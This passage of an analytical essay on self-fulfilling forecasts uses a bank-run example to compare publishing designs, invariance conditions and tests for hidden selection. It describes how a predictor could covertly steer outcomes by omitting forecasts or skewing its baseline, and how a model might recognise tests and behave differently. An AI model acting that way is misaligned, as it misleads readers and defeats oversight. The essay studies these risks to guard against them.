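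Moving the selection step out of the model works if the model lists all the self-fulfilling forecasts. If it lists only 3/4 when the number is below 20 and only 1/4 when the number is above 20, none of the designs in the table prevents the steering.

| What selects the forecast | Average movement per step, honest list | Average movement per step, shortened list |
|---|---|---|
| The steering predictor | 0.5 towards 20 | 0.5 towards 20 |
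| An even draw over the listed forecasts | None | 0.5 towards 20 |
| A rule that always picks the lowest | 0.5 downwards | 0.5 towards 20 |
| A person | Up to 0.5 in the direction the person chooses | 0.5 towards 20 |

With an honest list, the "always lowest" rule can't be used to aim for 20, but it pushes the number down indefinitely (or up, if the question is about a step down). A person can steer the number as effectively as the predictor could, though more openly.

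A list with one entry might look suspicious, but the model could also steer the number with a longer list. If it listed every forecast from 1/2 to 3/4 when the number was below 20, and every forecast from 1/4 to 1/2 when it was above, a uniform draw from the list would still move the number towards 20 by an average of 0.25 per step.

Heitzig's range has a similar weakness. If the silent baseline is 1/2, the least set contains only 1/2, because publishing 1/2 leads to 1/2, and the number doesn't drift. But the baseline is also an estimate from the model. If the model gives a baseline of 3/4 below 20 and 1/4 above it, the rule publishes those numbers and they come true. An error in the baseline could be detected only on steps where nobody published a forecast.

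### What the invariance condition rules out

Bengio and colleagues want to use a symmetry condition to exclude this kind of steering. The condition concerns relabellings of the possible futures that change neither the past nor any prior probabilities. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if relabelling the questions in this way doesn't change its answers. A training process is consequence-invariant if it treats two Predictors alike whenever they differ only by such a relabelling. The Bayesian posterior always satisfies the condition, because the relabelling changes neither the prior nor the data.

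For the random walk, one such relabelling swaps every future step up with a step down, and every forecast p with 1 − p. An invariant Predictor must therefore satisfy

Q(up at z) = 1 − Q(up at −z),

where z is the current position. At 0, it has to announce 1/2. If it announces 3/4 at −5, it has to announce 1/4 at 5. A predictor steering towards 20 would announce 3/4 at all three positions, so the condition rules it out.

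A random shift gives stronger protection. Suppose the number moves around a ring, and a random shift changes its position after the Predictor is released. Every position is then equally likely under the prior, and an invariant Predictor can't steer towards any particular one.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that, in the original example, a predictor that steers towards 0 passes the test, since 0 is its own mirror image. They also acknowledge that the strength of the protection depends on how many relabellings the Predictor's language can express, which they don't analyze. The result also depends on their assumption that the prior gives equal probability to all possible sets of published forecasts. If the prior instead assigned probability 1 to people publishing one particular set of self-consistent forecasts, the posterior would reproduce that set and still count as invariant.

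The condition is less informative about the bank, because calm and panic are not mirror images there. Swapping "run" and "no run" would turn the unstable forecast of 60% into 40% and the baseline of 30% into 70%, which would describe a different bank. This relabelling therefore isn't allowed, and we can't use the mirror argument to tell whether the model will wrongly drop 10% or 90% from the list.

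Bengio and colleagues require only the training process to be invariant, not the model it produces, because a partly trained Predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors. They admit that even invariant training is hard to verify from a model's behavior. If developers train many models from symmetrical random starting points, invariant training should produce equal numbers leaning each way. But a newspaper uses one model, which may lean the same way on every question, so a single random outcome of training could settle the choice for every bank.

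### Tests for hidden selection

The most direct test is to vary what the newspaper prints. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, in their setting, random variation makes a forecast's effect identifiable, at least for the forecasts the variation covers. They also simulated the effects of forecasts using US census data on income. Giving a learning program the recorded forecasts as an extra input made it worse at predicting what would happen under a new forecaster if those forecasts were deterministic, but if they included random noise, the program learned a relationship that carried over to the new forecaster.

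For the bank, such a test would need many cases. Suppose the model puts the chance of a run after printing 30% at 30% or more, when the true figure is 24.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the newspaper would have to print 30% for about 540 similar banks. That would cause about 80 more runs than printing 10% for the same banks. Varying the forecast only between 8% and 12% would be safer, but it would not show what happens at 30%. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that lenders face a similar obstacle, because regulation prevents them from assigning interest rates at random, as such a test would require.

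Existing practice sometimes provides a substitute. If a newspaper prints only "high risk" or "low risk", banks just above and just below the cutoff get different labels even though they are nearly alike. Comparing them shows how the label affects depositors, but without further assumptions the result holds only for banks near the cutoff. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues stress that any such analysis requires a record of the forecasts, which people often don't keep with the outcomes.

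Testers can avoid harming depositors by using simulated banks whose reaction functions they know. They could give the model pairs of banks with mirror-image curves and look at which forecasts it misses. Innocent errors should favor a run about as often as calm. If the errors favored runs in all of 20 independent pairs, chance would be a very poor explanation, because it would produce that result only about once in a million times. But a capable model might recognize the simulation and behave differently. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current systems can sometimes tell when someone is testing them.

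Other tests examine the training method. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses a small prediction problem with two random quantities, both averaging zero. The intended answer is to predict zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one makes the other less variable later, which reduces future errors. A learner fails the test if it takes advantage of this.

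Learners passed the test under ordinary training, but many failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. They failed although accuracy was measured the same way as before. Learners that had happened to make their own future easier to predict scored better, so population-based training copied them. In a simulated news recommender, the same method produced earlier and larger changes in users' interests.

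Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked in the small tests but not in the news recommender. Treutlein and Hudson point out that an outer search of this kind could also get around a stop-gradient. Bengio and colleagues' rules forbid developers from selecting models by what happens after release, but a newspaper could still do this unintentionally by switching to whichever supplier's forecasts have been most accurate.

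Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test their assumptions. Developers would train many models from different random starting points, group those with similar losses and search each group for dangerous ones. They could also check whether information available during training, such as the gradients, predicts which models are dangerous. If it did, training might be favoring those models by accident. With simulated banks, developers would count how many models in each group had lost the calm forecast. Finding many would refute the claim that such models are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it, because the search might have missed them.

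## What each design costs in usefulness

Suppose the model estimates depositors' reactions correctly, so that the search finds all three of the bank's self-consistent forecasts. The designs still give depositors different things to read and lead to different numbers of runs. The table compares the designs for a bank with a silent baseline of 30%. It assumes that the officials want as few runs as possible, that the written rule counts a run as the harm, and that the reaction to a range lies between the reactions to its two ends.

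| Design | What depositors read | Chance of a run afterwards | Who does the extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | Nothing | 30% | Nobody |
| Officials choose from the list | 10% | 10% | The program finds every entry, and officials compare them |
| Rule that picks the lowest predicted harm | 10% | 10% | People define the harm in advance, and the model estimates it |
| Equal draw over all three | 10%, 60% or 90% | 53.3% on average | The program finds every entry, and officials accept the result |
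| Equal draw over the two stable ones | 10% or 90% | 50% on average | The same, plus a check for stability |
| Random starting point, then re-forecasting | 10% or 90% | 42% on average | Officials choose how to draw the start and accept the result |
| Sealed forecast | 30% | 24.6% | Operators hide some answers and go without them |
| Least range | 10% to 30% | 10% to 24.6% | Depositors turn the range into a decision |
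| Even-handed range | 10% to 90% | 10% to 90% | The program finds every entry, and depositors interpret a very wide range |
| Score-maximising predictor | 100% | 94.6% | Nobody |

The human choice and the lowest-harm rule do best here. Depositors get one exact, correct number, and a run is unlikely. Both designs require the work listed in the last column, and people may dispute who should be allowed to choose or what counts as harm.

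All three lotteries do worse than printing nothing. Each forecast they produce is correct, but on average they raise the chance of a run above the 30% baseline, which is the chance with no forecast. The sealed forecast and the least range both lower that chance, but this is because the bank is fairly calm to begin with. If the baseline were 70%, the sealed forecast would be 70% and lead to a 71.8% chance of a run, and the least range would be 70% to 90%. Officials choosing from the list could still print 10% in that case.

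The number of runs isn't the only measure of usefulness, because a depositor can benefit from an accurate warning even if the bank fails. The earlier depositor pays $10 to withdraw and loses $40 if she stays and a run happens, so she should withdraw if the chance of a run is above 25%. If she knows the baseline but reads no forecast, she withdraws and pays $10. Under the equal draw over three forecasts, she stays when she reads 10%, which costs her $4 on average, and withdraws otherwise. Her average cost is $8, so the draw helps her even though it makes runs more common.

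The sealed forecast misleads her slightly. She reads 30% and withdraws for $10, although staying would have cost $9.84 on average. Whatever the price of withdrawing, this error could never cost her more than $2.16, which is 5.4% of $40. The even-handed range is less help, because she withdraws whether she goes by its midpoint or its highest number, as she would have done without it.

### What self-consistency leaves out

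Readers can rely on the number in a self-consistent forecast, but it may not be the most accurate forecast available or the one with the best consequences. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the machine-learning framework, separates two standards. A performatively stable model has the lowest average error of any model on the outcomes that follow its own release. A performatively optimal model has the lowest average error when each model is judged on the outcomes that its own release would produce.

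Their example is a coin with a feature X, which is either 1 or −1. The forecaster announces a probability of heads of 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is then

1/2 + μX + εθX.

Here μ is the difference X makes without the forecast's influence, ε is the strength of that influence, and θ is the value the forecaster chooses. Under squared error, the stable choice is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

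If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable forecast for a coin with X = 1 is 75%, which is correct. The optimal forecast is 83.3%, although the true probability after that announcement is only 76.7%. Exaggerating makes the coin a little more predictable and lowers the average squared error from 0.1875 to 0.1833. A forecaster who reports the correct number therefore has an average squared error about 2% higher, but readers avoid a forecast that is off by nearly seven points.

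"Optimal" means only that the model minimises the loss the designer picked. If that loss counted bank runs instead of errors, the best announcement for the bank would be close to 0%, which leads to an 8.1% chance of a run. Printing the honest 10% leads to about two more runs per hundred banks. But depositors who noticed that the newspaper always printed 0% would probably stop believing it, so the reduction might not last.

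Perdomo and colleagues also show that the stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is how fast the loss changes with the data and γ is how sharply it curves around its minimum. For a single yes-or-no forecast under squared error, this limit equals the steepest slope of the reaction function. If each percentage point added to a forecast moves the true probability by at most 0.05 points, the stable and optimal forecasts are within five points of each other. The bank's steepest slope is about 1.245, so the limit rules out nothing, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

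*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives a practical reason to settle for stability: it is easier to reach and certify than optimality. A newspaper can check a forecast of 10% against what happened at banks where it printed 10%. To show that 10% was optimal, the newspaper would have to know what every other forecast would have led to.

### What Perdomo proved can be predicted

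Perdomo's 2025 result concerns a demanding test called multicalibration. A forecaster passes if the average error is close to zero within every group in a chosen collection. One group might be small banks that received a forecast above 50%. The 1954 papers use a much weaker condition, which in this framework requires only that the average forecast equal the average outcome.

The method starts with an algorithm that forecasts one case at a time and receives each outcome before forecasting the next. For each possible forecast of a new case, one such algorithm adds up its errors on similar past occasions, giving more weight to the most similar, and then outputs a forecast at which those errors cancel. Its guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees the forecast before deciding the outcome, so it also holds however depositors react. The finished predictor keeps the forecasting rule from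 every round and picks one at random for each new case.

This works even for the regulator who rescues banks, because the tests this algorithm has to pass change only gradually with the forecast, so they barely distinguish 49.9% from 50%.

The method's error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases. With a hundred tests, Perdomo's bound guarantees errors below one percentage point, with 95% confidence, only after about 4.4 million cases. The real error may be much smaller than the bound. A school system or a lender could collect that much data far more easily than a newspaper that covers bank runs.

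Perdomo then shows that such a forecaster may tell people very little. Suppose an event's probability is always one point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a number just above it can come as close as needed to passing all the tests. The event then happens about half the time, the forecast is always about 50%, and the squared error is about 0.25, which is about the worst any forecast can do. If the forecaster had always announced 0%, the event would have happened 1% of the time, and the squared error would have been 0.01.

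Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. But the designs here are meant to take steering away from the predictor, and in this example accuracy doesn't determine which way to steer. Always announcing 100% would also give an error of 0.01, with the event happening 99% of the time. If the event is a bank run, people would gladly accept a forecast of 0% that is wrong by one percentage point. They have good reason not to let a predictor choose between 0% and 100% by its score, since both forecasts score the same.

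When forecasts strongly influence outcomes, a single stable model may be hard to find or may not exist. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this problem by running a learning algorithm whose average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, then picking at random among all the models it has produced. They prove that this mixture is stable on average, however people react. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a method that needs exponentially fewer trial releases. This matters for the bank, where each trial means printing a forecast and waiting to see how many runs follow.

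A stable mixture can still be a poor thing to publish. On the bank's curve, tossing a coin between 10% and 90% is stable because its squared error is 0.09, while the best fixed forecast for the resulting outcomes, 50%, has an error of 0.25. Always publishing 60% is also stable. The guarantee covers only the forecaster's record, so ten banks in a hundred could fail, or ninety.

### How people read ranges

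The range designs are harder for readers to understand than a single number, which matters in practice to central banks. *Anchors aweigh* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-part experiment for the Bank of England. The first part showed inflation forecasts in several formats to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts. Both groups found a single line easiest to understand. The public gave it 4.9 out of 7 on average, against 4.1 for a fan chart, which surrounds the central line with shaded bands for less likely outcomes.

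However, people could read the fan chart about as well as the single line. In every format, roughly 80% of the public correctly identified the most likely value. The single line contained no information about uncertainty, but only half of the public correctly answered that they couldn't tell how uncertain the forecast was. The other half thought there was little uncertainty.

In the second part, 1,600 people saw a forecast, then an error in it, then a revised forecast. At first, a single number moved their expectations towards the forecast slightly more than a fan chart did. After an error, expectations drifted away, especially if inflation had moved away from its target, but the drift was much smaller among people who had seen a fan chart. Revised forecasts only partly reversed the drift. Fan charts also gave people a more realistic idea of how uncertain inflation is, and the wider ones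 did this best.

This supports publishing uncertainty, but it gives weaker support to the ranges Heitzig proposes. A fan chart has a central line, and its bands show how likely different inflation rates are. The bank's "10% to 30%" is a range of probabilities with no center, and each probability depends on how people read the range. McMahon and colleagues' participants also couldn't affect the inflation they were shown, whereas depositors who misread a range may cause a run.

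A range may be easier for a program to use than for a depositor. Heitzig suggests that a safety check could release an answer, withhold it, or refer it to a person, depending on the range. If the limit on the risk of harm were 25%, for example, the check could release an answer with a range of 10% to 20%, withhold one with a range of 70% to 90%, and refer one with a range of 10% to 30%.

### Central banks

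Central banks regularly publish forecasts that affect what they forecast. If a central bank predicts high inflation, markets expect it to raise interest rates, and higher rates reduce inflation. *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026) illustrates the size of this effect with a model in which a surge in demand would add two percentage points to inflation over two years. The central bank's response halves that increase.

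Of the 25 central banks in the same survey, almost three quarters published fan charts in 2025, and about 45% published alternative scenarios, up from about a quarter before the Covid-19 pandemic. One reason for the shift is that a fan chart can't show two separate likely outcomes. In 2020 nobody knew whether a vaccine would arrive in time, and a fan centered on the average of the two cases was a poor guide to either. Publishing 50% for a bank that will settle at either 10% or 90% has the same defect.

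The Bank of England used to publish its most likely path for inflation, with a fan showing the uncertainty around it, on the assumption that interest rates would follow the path markets expected. This made the forecast hard to interpret. If markets expected a rate of 4% and the Bank forecast that inflation would then fall to 1.6%, below its 2% target, readers would conclude that the Bank meant to set a lower rate. Markets would adjust, and the forecast would no longer rest on what they expected. Alan Taylor, a member of the committee that sets the rate, calls this "a convoluted fixed-point problem". In *Central reservations* (2026), he adds that market rates have predicted actual rates very poorly for at least 20 years.

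After large forecast errors, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), made 12 recommendations, and the Bank agreed to act on all of them. According to City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform*, he wanted the Bank to eliminate fan charts, give less prominence to the central forecast and use more scenarios, but did not recommend that it publish its own path for interest rates. He objected that fan charts have "weak conceptual foundations" and get little public attention (MNI, *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*). Aikman and Barwell (2026) collected reactions from people who follow the Bank closely and found much discussion of what the review had left open, including whether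 the Bank should publish its preferred path for interest rates.

The Bank of England's new *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) examines past errors, as Bernanke had suggested. Taylor cites its finding that changes in energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine explain much of the largest inflation error. In April 2026 the Bank published three scenarios with no central forecast. By July, its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) again included a central projection, along with scenarios and policy simulations.

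Taylor's account of the April report shows how a list without a central number can mislead readers. He passes on a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, that people shown an odd number of scenarios may wrongly take the middle one as central. In April the forecast the Bank would traditionally have published lay between the two milder scenarios, so a reader who picked the middle one would have expected too severe a shock. Depositors shown 10%, 60% and 90% could make the same mistake with 60%. Taylor also argues that if a central bank gives no central view, markets and commentators will supply one.

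Other central banks avoid some of the guesswork by publishing the interest rates they expect to set. Sweden's Riksbank publishes a path produced by its staff, with a range around it, and the Federal Reserve publishes each policymaker's preferred path. Readers then get both the economic forecast and the policy it assumes. According to the survey of 25 central banks, markets may give such a path too much weight, and the bank may find it hard to depart from it.

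Forecasts that influence the economy can still be useful. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that the Bank of England's inflation forecasts were accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite large recent errors. But central banks have two advantages over the newspaper. An inflation target settles in advance which outcome they should aim for, and they can change interest rates if the economy heads elsewhere, whereas a newspaper that wants calm can only publish a forecast.

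### Where the costs are small and where they are large

If people hardly react to a forecast, the choice of design barely matters. Suppose the chance of a run is 29% when the newspaper prints nothing and 0.27 + 0.1p when it prints p. The only self-consistent forecast is 30%, so the result is the same whether officials, a rule or a lottery chooses. The sealed forecast is 29%, which leads to a chance of 29.9%, and both kinds of range run from 29% to 30%. Even a score-maximising predictor would announce 27.5%, which leads to a chance of 29.75%. Finding the self-consistent forecast also takes little computation. Each round of re-forecasting cuts the error tenfold, so two rounds reduce an error of 50 points to half a point. If the coefficient on p were 0.9 instead of 0.1, it would take 38 rounds to get the same error below one point.

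Requiring a correct forecast can do harm even when only one exists. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using an honest model only where there is a unique *desirable* self-consistent forecast, and their example of a nearly diagonal reaction function shows why uniqueness isn't enough. With a slope of 0.97, the only self-consistent forecast was 80%. If the event is a bank run and the chance of one without a forecast is 20%, every design that requires a correct forecast publishes 80% and causes about 60 more runs per hundred banks than silence would. Publishing the sealed forecast of 20% would lead to a 21.8% chance of a run, so it would be wrong by less than two points and do far less harm.

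Some strong reactions come from a decision someone makes based on the forecast. Farina and Perdomo describe schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Students just below the cutoff then graduate much more often than those just above it. As with the intensive care patients, forecasting each student's chances with and without the help avoids most of the loss. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves, in its setting, that fitting such forecasts once gives a model that is both stable and optimal. A school can forecast this way because it decides who gets the help, but no one makes a comparable decision for all of a bank's depositors, who each react to the published number.

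The designs lose the most usefulness when influence is strong and the correct forecasts are far apart, as they are for the bank. Linking many such questions together also makes the answer harder to compute. Anagnostides and colleagues show that this difficulty rises abruptly as feedback gets stronger. Finding an approximately stable model is still feasible when the strength of the feedback is a tiny amount above 1, but their hardness result applies once it is slightly higher.
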